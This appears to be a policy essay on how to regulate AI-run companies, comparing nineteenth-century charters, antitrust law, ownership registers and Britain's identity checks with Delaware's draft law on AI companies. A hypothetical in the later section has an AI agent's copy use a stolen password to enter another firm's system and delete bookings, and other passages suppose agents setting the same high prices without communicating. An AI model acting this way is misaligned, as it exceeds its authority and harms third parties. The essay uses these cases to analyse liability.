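Ohio's suit against Standard Oil achieved even less. The state's supreme court ruled in 1892 that the company had broken the law by joining its trust, but only ordered it to leave the trust. The court let the company keep its charter because the state had waited more than five years to sue. The trustees dissolved the trust so slowly that a later attorney general began contempt proceedings in 1897. In 1899, Standard Oil moved its businesses under a New Jersey holding company.

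In both cases the state could act against a legal entity but not the combination behind it. Revoking a working business's charter was also a harsh penalty, because it threatened employees and creditors who had done nothing wrong. A court might be less reluctant to dissolve an AI-run company with no employees, but the agents could continue through another company, as the sugar refiners did. Dissolution would be a greater setback if the company held something its successor could not easily replace, such as a banking licence or a long record with customers.

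A company that already exists can also defend itself in court. *American Frankenstein* (Atkinson, 2021) traces how corporations in the United States acquired constitutional rights during local fights over regulation. Many Americans thought of a corporation as the public's child or servant, with particular duties and few rights. Corporate lawyers replied by comparing shareholders to persecuted racial minorities, and federal judges gradually accepted that corporations had constitutional rights. A railway resisting a rate law in 1880 had property and constitutional claims to defend, unlike an applicant who was refused a charter in 1820. A legislature that expects to tighten its rules for AI-run companies therefore has reason to say so before the first one registers.

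### The Sherman Act and the plans for federal charters

In 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Act, which made it a crime to monopolize interstate trade or to combine to restrain it, wherever the companies involved had incorporated. The act failed its first major test in 1895, when the Supreme Court rejected the federal government's challenge to American Sugar's purchases of rival refiners in Philadelphia. The Court ruled that refining sugar was manufacturing, not commerce, so the act did not cover it.

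The courts did apply the act to competitors who agreed on prices. This may have encouraged competitors to merge, since a single company could set its prices without an agreement. Lamoreaux counted more than 1,800 firms that disappeared into consolidations between 1895 and 1904.

The Sherman Act became more effective in 1904, when the Supreme Court dissolved Northern Securities, a New Jersey holding company that controlled two competing railways. The company's lawyers argued that New Jersey had authorized it to own the shares, but the majority held that a state charter did not exempt a company from federal law. In 1911 the court broke Standard Oil into 34 companies. It could bind the whole group, whereas Ohio had been able to give orders only to an Ohio company.

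Even so, the order to break up Standard Oil came late and changed less than one might expect from the number of new companies. Standard's share of refining had already fallen from about 90 per cent to about 65 per cent as competitors opened new oilfields. Its shareholders received shares in all the new companies, so at first the same people owned them all.

A similar rule for AI agents could stop one group of agents from controlling several companies that claimed to compete, whichever states had registered the companies. Price-fixing would be harder to prosecute because the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade requires an agreement, and copies of one model working for rival shops might all set the same high price without communicating.

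Some officials wanted the national government to take over the chartering of large companies. In 1903 Congress created the Bureau of Corporations, which could investigate interstate businesses, and its first head soon proposed requiring them to have a federal licence. A 1908 bill would have let companies register with the Bureau and submit their contracts for approval in advance. In 1910 President Taft proposed voluntary federal charters. A company that took one could have issued shares only for cash or fairly valued property, and would have had to report regularly to the government and generally own no shares in other companies. In return, federal law would have protected it from state interference.

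Congress passed none of these plans. Some opponents thought the plans took too much power from the states, and others feared that a federal charter would shelter the trusts. Taft's version was also weak because a company that disliked the terms could have kept its New Jersey charter. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission and restricted purchases of shares in competitors, but left incorporation to the states. Companies could still buy a competitor's factories instead of its shares until Congress restricted that too in 1950.

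### Disclosure to investors

Kansas began to regulate the sale of shares in 1911, with a law that let an official block offerings he thought unfair. Other states copied it, but sellers could avoid a state's officials by mailing their offers from outside the state. After the crash of 1929, Congress required companies to disclose information, but did not have federal officials judge whether the shares were a good investment. The Securities Act of 1933 required a company selling shares to the public across state lines to publish its accounts and describe its business, and made it liable for false statements. A 1934 act required companies listed on stock exchanges to keep reporting.

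Economists have long disputed whether the disclosure required by the Securities Act of 1933 benefits investors. George Stigler compared new share issues before and after the act and reported in 1964 that buyers had done little better on average, though their results varied less. Congress made a better comparison possible that year by extending the reporting rules to larger companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen estimated in 2006 that shares of the companies most affected beat those of similar listed companies by 11.5 to 22.1 per cent from when the law was proposed until it took effect. Investors evidently valued the information. Disclosure did not prevent every fraud, since Enron filed audited accounts until shortly before it collapsed in 2001.

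Disclosure worked partly because companies wanted access to an exchange. In 1999 a quotation service for small American companies began to remove those that did not file federal reports. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found that about three-quarters of the companies that had not been filing were removed, and many moved to a less regulated market. Shares in the companies that stayed became easier to trade.

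A similar control on AI-run companies would limit their access to customers or capital until they met its conditions. An online marketplace could require each company to publish its accounts, its serious errors and the name of its human supervisor before selling anything. Some companies would leave for a marketplace with no such rule, as the small companies did in 1999. Securities law would not cover an AI-run company that paid for its computing power out of earnings and never sold shares.

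### Emails asking for an anonymous company

None of these controls can be used against an owner nobody can identify. The Financial Action Task Force tells governments to ensure that investigators can trace every shell company to its beneficial owner. In many countries this depends on private firms that form companies for customers and are supposed to check who those customers are. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms made these checks by sending more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of them in 182 countries.

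The later account by Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, gives the details of the first round, in 2010 and 2011:

1. The researchers searched the internet for firms that formed companies and found 3,773. Of these, 1,785 were in the United States, 444 in other OECD countries, 505 in offshore financial centres and 1,039 in developing countries.
2. They invented 21 consultants, each with a common man's name from his supposed country. The consultants wanted a company in order to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential.
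3. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers varied the consultant's nationality and some of the wording at random.
4. They wrote again after about a week if a firm did not answer. They approached each firm a second time at least three months later, under a different identity.
5. They classed a firm as compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo identity document, partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it asked for no such document.

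The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, sending about 5,400 emails to firms from a larger pool. The published percentages do not add up to exactly 100.

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identity document required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified copy accepted | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identity document required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

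A customer who wanted an untraceable company would have had to write to about eleven firms in the first round and ten in the second. Among the firms willing to sell a company, the share that asked for no identification rose from about 30 to about 40 per cent. Findley and colleagues warn against making much of the change, because the second pool contained different firms. Still, the figures suggest that a decade of new rules had not made anonymous companies noticeably harder to buy.

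Random variations in the emails tested whether firms were more careful with riskier customers. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that firms offered fewer anonymous companies when an email hinted at terrorism or mentioned the American tax authority, but they also gave fewer compliant replies. Offers to pay extra and hints of corruption also reduced compliance, though fewer firms answered the emails that hinted at corruption. Telling firms about the international rule had no significant effect.

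Firms in rich countries were more willing to provide a company without identification than firms in the offshore centres those countries had long criticized. A customer would have needed to approach more than 25 offshore firms to find one that asked for no identification, but only about ten in OECD countries. American firms ignored 78 per cent of the emails. Of their 660 replies, 274 offered a company without any identification and only 62 asked for a document.

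Some firms that seemed willing by email might still have asked for a passport before taking the money. Others may have ignored the emails because they looked suspicious, which would make the industry more careful than it appears. Neither possibility changes the finding that a persistent customer would soon have found a willing seller. An AI agent could email a thousand firms in an afternoon, so a rule that made an anonymous company ten times harder to find would hardly slow it.

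### The American ownership register

Congress tried to close this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The act defined beneficial owners as individuals who controlled a company or owned at least a quarter of it. An AI-run company would have had to look for a human who met the definition.

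The register barely operated. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), reporting began on 1 January 2024, three years after Congress passed the act over President Trump's veto, and tens of millions of companies had to report. Federal judges in Texas suspended the requirement nationwide around the deadline for existing companies, and it resumed only on 18 February 2025. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the act against American companies or citizens, and it formally exempted them in March 2025.

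A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026, and FinCEN announced that it would delete the information Americans had already supplied. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) says the exemption covers 99.9 per cent of businesses and the deletion is due by February 2027. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the rule and save the data, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). The exemption remains in force while the case continues.

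The Treasury ended most reporting to the register by changing its own rules, not because of a court ruling. A federal appeals court upheld the act in December 2025, though its opponents have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The American experience therefore shows little about whether an ownership register catches criminals, but a good deal about how easily an administration can abandon one.

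It also gives foreign owners an incentive to form their companies in the United States. A company formed in the Marshall Islands that registers to do business in an American state must still report its foreign owners, but the same owners could form a Delaware company and report nothing. Banks must still identify the owners of their corporate customers. Since February 2026, they may limit the check to a customer's first account, unless they have reason to doubt what they were told or their own risk procedures require another check.

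### Britain's identity checks

Britain has had a public register of company owners since 2016, but for years nobody checked the entries. Findley and colleagues found owners listed as Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and Mr XXXXXX. A 2023 act gave Companies House, the British registrar, power to reject and remove false information. Since 18 November 2025, a new company cannot register until its directors have proved their identity, usually online with an identity document. People who control the company, through shares or otherwise, must prove theirs within 14 days after it forms. Directors and controllers of existing companies had about a year to do so.

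By 11 November 2026, 88.1 per cent of companies had met the identity verification requirement, according to Salvador (2026) in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. Roughly 600,000 had not. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that the checks also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data.

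Some owners seem to have updated their companies' records or applied to close them when the checks began. In the two weeks after the start date, companies reported 18,200 changes to the people who controlled them, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. Applications to close a company rose by 24 per cent over the following months, according to Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026). The figures don't show how many of these owners were fraudsters and how many were, for example, closing a dormant company to avoid the paperwork.

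The first punishments came in September 2026, when a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307, plus costs, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). One had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague go on acting as a director. Fines this small may prompt a forgetful director to comply, but they would not deter anyone using a company to steal.

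More serious offenders can hire people with genuine documents, because an identity check shows that a director exists but not that he runs the company. Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes a community in Northern Ireland where criminals used social media to find residents who would sell their personal details, then set up companies in their names. Officials discovered the scheme in March 2026, after the checks had become compulsory, and began to examine every application from the area. Hoel and Aguirre have not solved this problem of paid nominees.

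The system also relies on the kind of firm that did badly in the shell company experiment. Accountants, lawyers and formation agents can verify their own clients if they are based in Britain and a British body supervises their compliance with money laundering rules. By March 2026 they had verified 783,000 people, and Companies House had suspended 74 firms and ended the authorization of another 56. The High Court closed three connected companies after officials found that they had helped overseas clients register more than 11,000 British companies without proper checks.

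Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, so an AI-run company there needs a verified human before it can be formed. A registry of AI agents, which Hoel and Aguirre also propose, could use the same check to link each agent to a person. The registry would need shorter deadlines than Britain's. Fourteen days is a reasonable time for a shareholder to prove their identity, but in that time an agent could open accounts, trade and empty the company.

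### The price of a company

Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registration to discourage people from forming large numbers of A-corps. Britain raised its fee for incorporating a company online from £12 to £50 in May 2024, and to £100 in February 2026. Your Company Formations (2026), a formation agent, reports how many new companies were formed in the first quarter of each year.

| First quarter | Fee | New companies |
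|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £12 | 214,185 |
| 2022 | £12 | 207,429 |
| 2023 | £12 | 241,755 |
| 2024 | £12 | 247,089 |
| 2025 | £50 | 213,276 |
| 2026 | £50 in January, then £100 | 206,251 |

New company registrations fell by almost 14 per cent between early 2024 and early 2025, after the registration fee rose from £12 to £50. But the two years before the increase were unusually busy, and founders formed about as many companies in early 2025 as in early 2021, when the fee was still £12. Some founders may have registered in early 2024 to avoid the increase, which would exaggerate the fall. Companies House also began to question suspicious applications and require a proper office address in March 2024. The higher fee probably discouraged some founders, but these figures are not enough to estimate how many.

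The second increase is even harder to judge because it came less than three months after the identity checks began. Sumsub (2025), a company that sells identity checks, cites a report in *The Times* that founders registered 18,199 companies in the week before the checks began and fewer than 13,000 in each of the five weeks before Christmas. Much of that drop must have occurred because founders had rushed to register before the deadline. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026* (2026) shows that registrations recovered by nearly 11 per cent in the next quarter, to 204,612. Over the financial year to March 2026, registrations rose slightly, from 801,871 to 815,280.

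Founders formed 192,287 companies from April to June 2026, the first full quarter at £100, according to Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026). The official annual total and the third-quarter figure in SME Web's *New incorporations down in 2025* imply roughly 207,000 in the same months of 2025, a fall of about 7 per cent. Some online services were down for several days in June 2026, which may account for part of the fall.

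Together the fee increases, the checks and the end of the boom reduced registrations by perhaps a fifth from their peak. A fee of this size is minor for somebody starting one business but matters more to anyone who needs companies in bulk. Registering the 11,000 companies in the High Court case would have cost £132,000 at the old fee and £1.1 million at the new one. An operator who wanted thousands of AI-run companies would also have to pay the new fee for each one.

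### Striking companies off

Britain removes companies almost as fast as it creates them. In the year to March 2026 it dissolved 787,261 companies, about one for every seven on the register. Very few of them had done anything that needed official investigation.

Between April and June 2026, a little over half of the companies that left the register had applied for removal. The registrar removed another 67,815 by compulsory strike-off, and liquidators closed the remaining 8,057. The registrar can start a compulsory strike-off when a company has no directors, misses its annual filings or otherwise seems to have stopped trading. It publishes a warning in the *Gazette*, the official journal. If nobody gives a good reason to keep the company, the registrar removes it and publishes a second notice, which dissolves it. The registrar has a faster procedure for companies registered on a false basis,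 but started it against only 183 companies in those three months.

Cases brought for misconduct are even rarer. Companies House referred 231 cases to the Insolvency Service in the year to March 2026. The Insolvency Service completed 14 investigations as a result, and the High Court closed five companies.

Compulsory strike-off works well for clearing away abandoned companies but is a poor way to stop harmful ones, because a company that files on time is safe from it. An AI agent could meet every filing deadline. Owners can even benefit when their company is struck off. Some let a company be dissolved with its debts unpaid and carry on the same business through a new one. Creditors can object or ask a court to restore the company, but only if they notice. Until 2021 the Insolvency Service usually could not investigate the directors of a dissolved company unless somebody had it restored first.

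The closest equivalent for AI agents would be a credential that expires unless a human renews it. If it expired, the agent would lose its authority to sign contracts and spend money, without anybody having to prove misconduct. Like the A-corp's tokens, the credential would restrain an agent only where somebody checked it.

### Registers compared with banks and courts

Britain's rules for foreign companies that own land show why it helps to control something a company needs. Companies House had registered 33,100 of these companies by March 2026. A company that refuses to name its owners cannot easily sell its land, let it or borrow against it. This restriction applies without anyone having to find the owner or collect a fine. Fines have worked less well, and Companies House has identified penalties it was unlikely to recover. Registration also has limits. The public register names the trustee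 when a trust is involved but omits the other information about the trust.

Every sizeable business needs a bank, but banks' record is too poor for governments to rely on them and give up on registers. Findley and colleagues note that money-laundering and related scandals have affected every member of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. In 2019 the executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force said there was "a 100% failure rate" in the precautions it expects banks to take, which he blamed on box-ticking.

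The second round of the shell company experiment included a companion study of requests for corporate bank accounts. Responses again varied little with how risky the customer appeared. Requests for accounts seem to have produced fewer offers that required no identification than requests for companies did, but the published figures conflict. The counts imply a rate of about 2 per cent and the percentages imply about 6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for companies.

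Registration also worked better in some places than this pattern implies. From about 2000, rich countries pressed offshore centres to tighten their rules, and by 2010 many had stricter laws than the countries pressing them. Findley and colleagues compared a score for each jurisdiction's laws in 2010 with how its formation firms behaved in the experiment, and found that firms in places with stricter laws complied more often. They call the relationship relatively strong, but it accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation between places, and the United States did much worse than expected from its laws. Britain's checks on new directors also take effect at registration, and they work because a company cannot exist until its directors pass.

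Under the more successful controls, a company had to comply before it could get something it wanted, such as an exchange listing, a sale of land or the formation of a new company. Fines, charter suits and strike-off, by contrast, required an official to discover a problem first. Banks also check customers before opening an account, but, like formation firms, they earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away.

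Cloud providers would be in the same position if a legislature made them check who was behind each AI agent, because they would lose a sale whenever they refused a customer. A regulator could measure how often they refuse by repeating the shell company experiment with invented customers who ask to run an agent without offering identification.

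## Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies, read against both kinds of charter

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create a form of AI-run company called the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Setting one up would involve both nineteenth-century procedures. A committee would first decide whether an applicant may have an AIC, as legislatures once did with special charters. The applicant would then create the company by filing a certificate, as founders do under a general incorporation law.

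### From a resolution to a draft

Delaware's legislature set up an AI Commission in 2024 to study state policy on AI, according to Delaware Public Media (2026). In 2025 a joint resolution directed the commission to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test a product under supervision while the state relaxes some of its rules. Members of both parties sponsored the resolution, and according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, Governor Matt Meyer signed it on 23 July 2025.

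The state's press release of the same day, Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), listed corporate governance as one field alongside biotechnology, health care, chemicals and financial services. It did not present the sandbox as a programme for AI-run companies. Government Technology reported that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that "we have way more questions than any kind of answer".

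A committee of the commission worked on the subject for about a year. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the bill's main drafter, according to Spotlight Delaware. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee, argued that the state could not wait, because Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms and it was unclear who was responsible for their mistakes. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox. The draft that followed is much more restrictive than Cuban's suggestion.

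### The committee's decision

The first of the draft's two chapters, Chapter 80, creates the sandbox and the committee that controls entry to it. The committee has ten voting members. Four sit because of their office: the Secretary of State (who chairs the committee), the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor appoints two lawyers and two people with experience of AI, and the Secretary of State appoints two more members. The governor and the Secretary of State can dismiss these six appointees at will. Four legislators attend without a vote. A decision needs six votes, so the six appointees could approve an applicant even if everyone else on the committee objected.

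An application would go through these steps:

1. A company or other entity formed in Delaware describes what it wants its agent to do, the risks to customers and strangers, and how it would end the test. It lists the state rules it wants to escape, discloses past convictions and investigations, and swears that it can shut the agent down.
2. The Secretary of State's office consults the agencies that enforce those rules and makes a recommendation within ten business days. An agency can veto an exemption from its own rules.
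3. The committee decides within 30 days, though it can take longer. It asks whether the applicant understands the project and has a sufficient plan to test, monitor and end it while protecting the other side.
4. If the committee approves, its order lists the exemptions and any conditions. The applicant may then form an AIC and has up to 24 months to finish the test.

The draft's approval process closely resembles special chartering. A committee of officials judges one project at a time and can give a successful applicant privileges that other businesses lack. Nobody can appeal against a refusal, and the committee need not give reasons. For one kind of company, the draft would give the committee the kind of choices that Delaware's constitutional convention of 1896–97 took away from the legislature.

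The old procedure was more open in one respect. Some states made petitioners advertise their requests, but the draft requires no public notice of an application and gives neighbours and competitors no chance to object.

The committee would have more power after approval than most legislatures had. The Secretary of State could suspend a participant at once, and order its AIC to dissolve, on reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law, going beyond its application or doing something "harmful to the interests of this State". Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that officials could ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC, but under this part of the draft they would not need a court. New York and Ohio had to sue to take away a charter. The participant could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. An agent can empty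 a bank account in minutes, which is a good reason to let an official suspend it immediately, but a weaker reason to deny its owner a later hearing before a judge.

Chapter 80 also limits whom an AIC may deal with, perhaps by accident. An AIC may test its service only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and individuals are not entities under the draft. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell to a restaurant company but not to a diner. Other clauses mention complaints about consumer protection, which suggests that the drafters expected ordinary customers.

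### The filing that follows

Chapter 81 of the draft resembles a general incorporation law. The founder files a certificate that gives the company's name, owner, purpose, registered office and registered agent, and states that an AI agent manages the company. The Secretary of State must accept the certificate once the founder has paid, unless it breaks the law or her rules, so she has no power under this chapter to refuse it because she dislikes the business.

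She would still have more influence than the official who received certificates under Delaware's 1899 act, because she would write the rules that filings must follow and set the minimum capital. In 1899 the legislature set that minimum in the statute, so only the legislature could change it.

For now the founder must first get the committee's approval, because Chapter 81 is "subject in all respects" to Chapter 80. But Spotlight Delaware reported that Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that "we want to be able to exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox" if the tests went well. If a later legislature kept Chapter 81 and let Chapter 80 lapse, Delaware would have a general law for AI-run companies. An individual could then form one directly, whereas the sandbox admits only entities.

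Much of the protection that the AIC's supporters describe would go too, because it is in Chapter 80:

- the warnings an AIC must give the businesses it deals with
- the owner's sworn statement that it can switch the agent off
- the duty to report accidents and open records to officials
- the duty to keep records for two years after the test
- the Secretary of State's power to suspend a company without going to court

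The exemptions from other state laws would also end, which would benefit the public. The capital requirement, the purpose limit, the single owner and the agent's duty to keep a signed record of its actions would remain. Creditors, the Attorney General or the Secretary of State could still ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC.

### The conditions and their older equivalents

| Condition | Delaware's draft | Nineteenth-century equivalent |
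|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Any lawful business except banking, but each AIC must file a "reasonably detailed" statement and stay within it | An 1831 Maine charter listed the goods a company could make; Delaware's 1899 law asked for the nature of the business |
| Capital | A minimum set by the Secretary of State, in cash or near-cash, which the owner must maintain | New York's 1811 law set a maximum of $100,000; Delaware's 1899 law required at least $1,000 to begin |
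| Owners | Exactly one, either an individual or a Delaware entity | At least three founders in Delaware in 1899; one was enough in Iowa in 1847 |
| Owning other companies | An AIC may not be the owner of an AIC | Corporations generally could not own shares in one another until New Jersey allowed it in 1888–89 |
| Duration | Perpetual, though each test lasts up to 24 months | Usually twenty to fifty years; Delaware allowed perpetual companies in 1899 |
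| Disclosure | "AIC" in the name, and a warning before each new business relationship that the company is a temporary test the state does not endorse | Britain required "Limited" in the name from 1855; Connecticut required annual reports to the state from 1837 |

The capital rule has changed from a maximum to a minimum. Legislators in 1811 feared that corporations would grow too large, while Delaware's drafters are more concerned that an AIC will have too little money to pay its debts. The draft does not limit how large an AIC may become.

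The purpose limit is stricter than in modern company law but easy to change, because the owner can file a new statement at any time. During the sandbox, the company would also have to stay within its approved application. Spotlight Delaware's reporter asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He conceded the point, saying "fair enough", but said he did not believe a company would do that. Only the committee's judgment and any federal requirements would prevent it.

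The draft also revives an old problem with purpose limits. An AIC has power to act only within its stated purpose, so it could refuse to pay a seller on the ground that the contract fell outside that purpose. The seller could not easily plead ignorance, because the draft treats outsiders as knowing everything in the AIC's public filings. A single clause making such contracts binding would solve the problem.

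Two of the ownership rules are easy to get around. An AIC may not own another AIC, but the draft does not forbid it from owning an ordinary LLC, which could then own the second AIC. The single owner also need not be human. The certificate could name an LLC as the owner, and another company could own that LLC. The owner gives the name of a human representative to the registered agent (the firm that receives legal papers for the AIC), but that person need not own or control anything.

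If the owner dies, goes bankrupt or dissolves, and nobody replaces it, the AIC dissolves. This rules out a memberless AIC of the kind Bayern described, but not an AIC owned by a memberless LLC, if Bayern is right that such an LLC is possible.

### When the owner loses the shield

An AIC's owner would normally have limited liability, but the draft removes or weakens this protection in four situations.

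- **Too little capital.** When it acted, the AIC must have had enough capital for its business, been able to pay its debts as they fell due, and held assets worth more than its liabilities plus the minimum capital. If it did not, a court may hold the owner responsible on the ground that the AIC was its agent or instrument. The draft permits this but does not make it automatic.
- **Fraud or wilful lawbreaking.** The owner is liable if it used the AIC for either. The draft counts a violation as wilful even if the offender only should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.
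- **Business outside the stated purpose.** The owner is liable if it caused or allowed such business and knew, or should have known, that it was outside the purpose.
- **The owner's own conduct.** Other laws still apply, so a person whom an owner injured through its own negligence could sue it in the ordinary way.

Another clause might make the owner liable for far more. The owner must add capital "as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and a creditor can enforce that duty. A large court judgment against an AIC would leave it short of capital, so the owner would apparently have to make up the difference, however large. Yet the draft provides that an owner is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely for being the owner. Zeberkiewicz has described this liability shield as the incentive to enter the sandbox, so a court might well read the duty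 to add capital more narrowly. The legislature should settle the point before anyone relies on either clause.

The draft deals more directly with proving what an agent intended. It presumes that an agent meant to do whatever it did and to cause the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If an agent sends a thousand false invoices, the victims do not have to search its reasoning logs for a plan to cheat them. The draft also presumes that the agent and the AIC know anything the agent can work out from its training, which for a current language model includes a good deal of law.

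These presumptions would help most in civil cases. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. An AIC facing criminal charges could object to these presumptions on the same ground. The presumptions also cover only the agent and its company, so a victim seeking the owner's money would still have to show what the owner did or should have known.

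Anyone who wants only limited liability can already form an ordinary LLC and let software run it. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco, with no special legal form, where an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff. An AIC would offer its owner clearer legal authority for the agent, some added protection against liability for the agent's acts, and exemptions from state rules. In return the owner would accept a capital requirement, reporting duties and supervision that an LLC does not have.

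The businesses most likely to apply are therefore those that want an exemption enough to accept the supervision, like the founders who sought special charters when they could have filed a certificate. A committee that saw mostly such applicants would learn more about exemptions than about how ordinary AI-run companies behave.

### A company whose agent starts a thousand copies

Suppose the committee approves Tidewater Freight AIC, which arranges refrigerated transport for food wholesalers. Its owner is an LLC belonging to one woman. The Secretary of State has set the minimum capital at $250,000, a figure invented for this example because the draft gives none. Tidewater has $400,000 in cash and owes $100,000, so it has $50,000 more than the minimum.

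Tidewater's agent starts a thousand copies of itself and assigns each to a different haulage firm. Tidewater is still one company with one certificate, one registration number and one annual tax bill of $1,000, and the draft requires no new filing, payment or capital for the copies. If the owner had formed a thousand AICs instead, they would have needed a combined $250 million in minimum capital and paid $1 million a year in tax, and the committee would have had to authorize each one.

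The draft requires a separate application for each "innovation", but not for each agent. It defines the manager as "the AI agent" that the owner has designated, but leaves unclear whether a copy is the same agent or a new one. The private operating agreement must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training, and the owner must correct the summary if copies make it inaccurate. During the sandbox, the committee could limit the number of copies as a condition of approval. Under Chapter 81 alone, the company would not have to tell anyone outside it how many copies there were.

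Copy 614 finds a password in an email, uses it to enter a haulier's scheduling system and deletes bookings that are in its way. As a result, a vaccine maker that has never heard of Tidewater loses a $2 million shipment. This raises the question of who pays for the loss.

Tidewater would probably be liable, because the manager is the company's agent and the copy was doing work the manager had given it. The vaccine maker could also use the presumption of intent, arguing that a prudent person would have foreseen trouble from giving a thousand copies access to email and other firms' systems. But the draft has no rule like the one proposed for A-corps, which would treat anything an agent did with the company's credentials as the company's own act. Tidewater could therefore argue that copy 614 was not its manager and had exceeded its instructions, and a court would have to decide under the general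 law of agency.

If Tidewater lost, it would owe $2.1 million and have $400,000. Delaware would take its $1,000 tax first, because the draft gives the tax priority in an insolvency. If there were no legal costs and the other creditors shared the rest in proportion to their claims, the vaccine maker would receive $380,000 and lose $1.62 million. The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it, so insurance would help only if the owner had chosen to buy it or the committee had insisted on it.

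The vaccine maker would next pursue the LLC that owns Tidewater. Tidewater met the fixed minimum at the time of the accident, but it also needed "sufficient capital" for its business, and $400,000 may be too little for a company with a thousand agents in other firms' systems. Only this part of the capital test could depend on the number of copies. The vaccine maker could instead try to enforce the owner's duty to restore Tidewater's capital. Tidewater would need more than $2.35 million in assets to cover its liabilities and the minimum, so the LLC would owe Tidewater at least $1.95 million.

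Winning that argument might yield little money. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies to the sandbox, but the LLC might have spent its money since. The LLC's human owner has ordinary limited liability, so she would pay only if she had done something wrong herself, such as ignoring a warning about the stolen password. If Chapter 80 lapsed, the LLC would not have to show that it had any money beyond its contribution to the AIC.

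Keeping all thousand copies in one company has an advantage for victims, because every copy's mistakes put the same $400,000 at risk. This gives the agents a shared interest in preventing mistakes, as Arbel and colleagues want. But the sum does not rise with the number of copies that could cause harm. The committee could correct this by tying the required capital or insurance to what the agents can do, and the Secretary of State could try to do the same through her power to set the minimum.

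### Dissolution and the end of the programme

An AIC dissolves when its operating agreement provides for it, when its owner decides to dissolve it, or when it has no owner. The Court of Chancery can also dissolve it for cause, including when it has too little capital, acts unlawfully or outside its purpose, or goes 30 days without an AI agent. The last ground reverses the usual requirement that a human be in charge. If the agent fails, the owner must run the company and has 30 days to designate another agent.

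Dissolution would give the vaccine maker a timetable for its claim. A dissolved company can write to creditors it knows about and give them at least 120 days to respond. If it rejects a claim, the creditor has 90 days to sue. The company can also invite other claims through a newspaper notice, after which claimants have three years. If claims remain unpaid, the owner must return up to the amount it took out after dissolution. These rules are much like those for ordinary companies, and they deal with money. The only provision for stopping the agents is the shutdown plan in Chapter 80, which refers to "the AI agent" in the singular.

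A larger problem is that, under the dates at the end of the draft, the act could expire before the committee delivers its final report. If the governor signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the sandbox would open by 1 January 2028 at the latest. It would close 30 months after opening, so it could run until 1 July 2030, the day the whole act expires, 36 months after signing. The final report is not due until six months after the last test ends, so it could arrive as late as January 2031. Even if the sandbox opened on the day of signing, the report might not appear until the day the act expired.

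Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the programme would leave legislators "a full record for deciding how to legislate". Under these dates, legislators might have to decide whether to extend the law before they had the report. The committee can publish interim reports, and requiring one twelve months before the law expires would fix this.

The draft also doesn't provide for AICs that still exist when the law expires. Participants must wind down their tests, but an AIC's duration is perpetual, and the three years the law gives claimants could end after the law itself expires. Other Delaware law might preserve those claims, but a short clause in the draft would be safer.

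### Critics and the state's replies

The draft would exempt nearly everything that applicants and participants submit from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, including their regular reports and accident notices. Quinn reports that this has raised questions about transparency and accountability. Officials could share the records with other agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries. The public would see the certificate of formation and, eventually, the committee's final report.

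Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the programme as a test "in daylight, under supervision". The programme is supervised, but a wholesaler deciding whether to use Tidewater could not look up its earlier accidents. The draft could require the committee to publish each exemption it grants and each serious accident, while still protecting trade secrets and security weaknesses, which a business has good reason to keep confidential. The history of special charters is a reason to publish the exemptions in particular, because outsiders cannot easily detect favouritism if they cannot compare the successful applicants with the rest.

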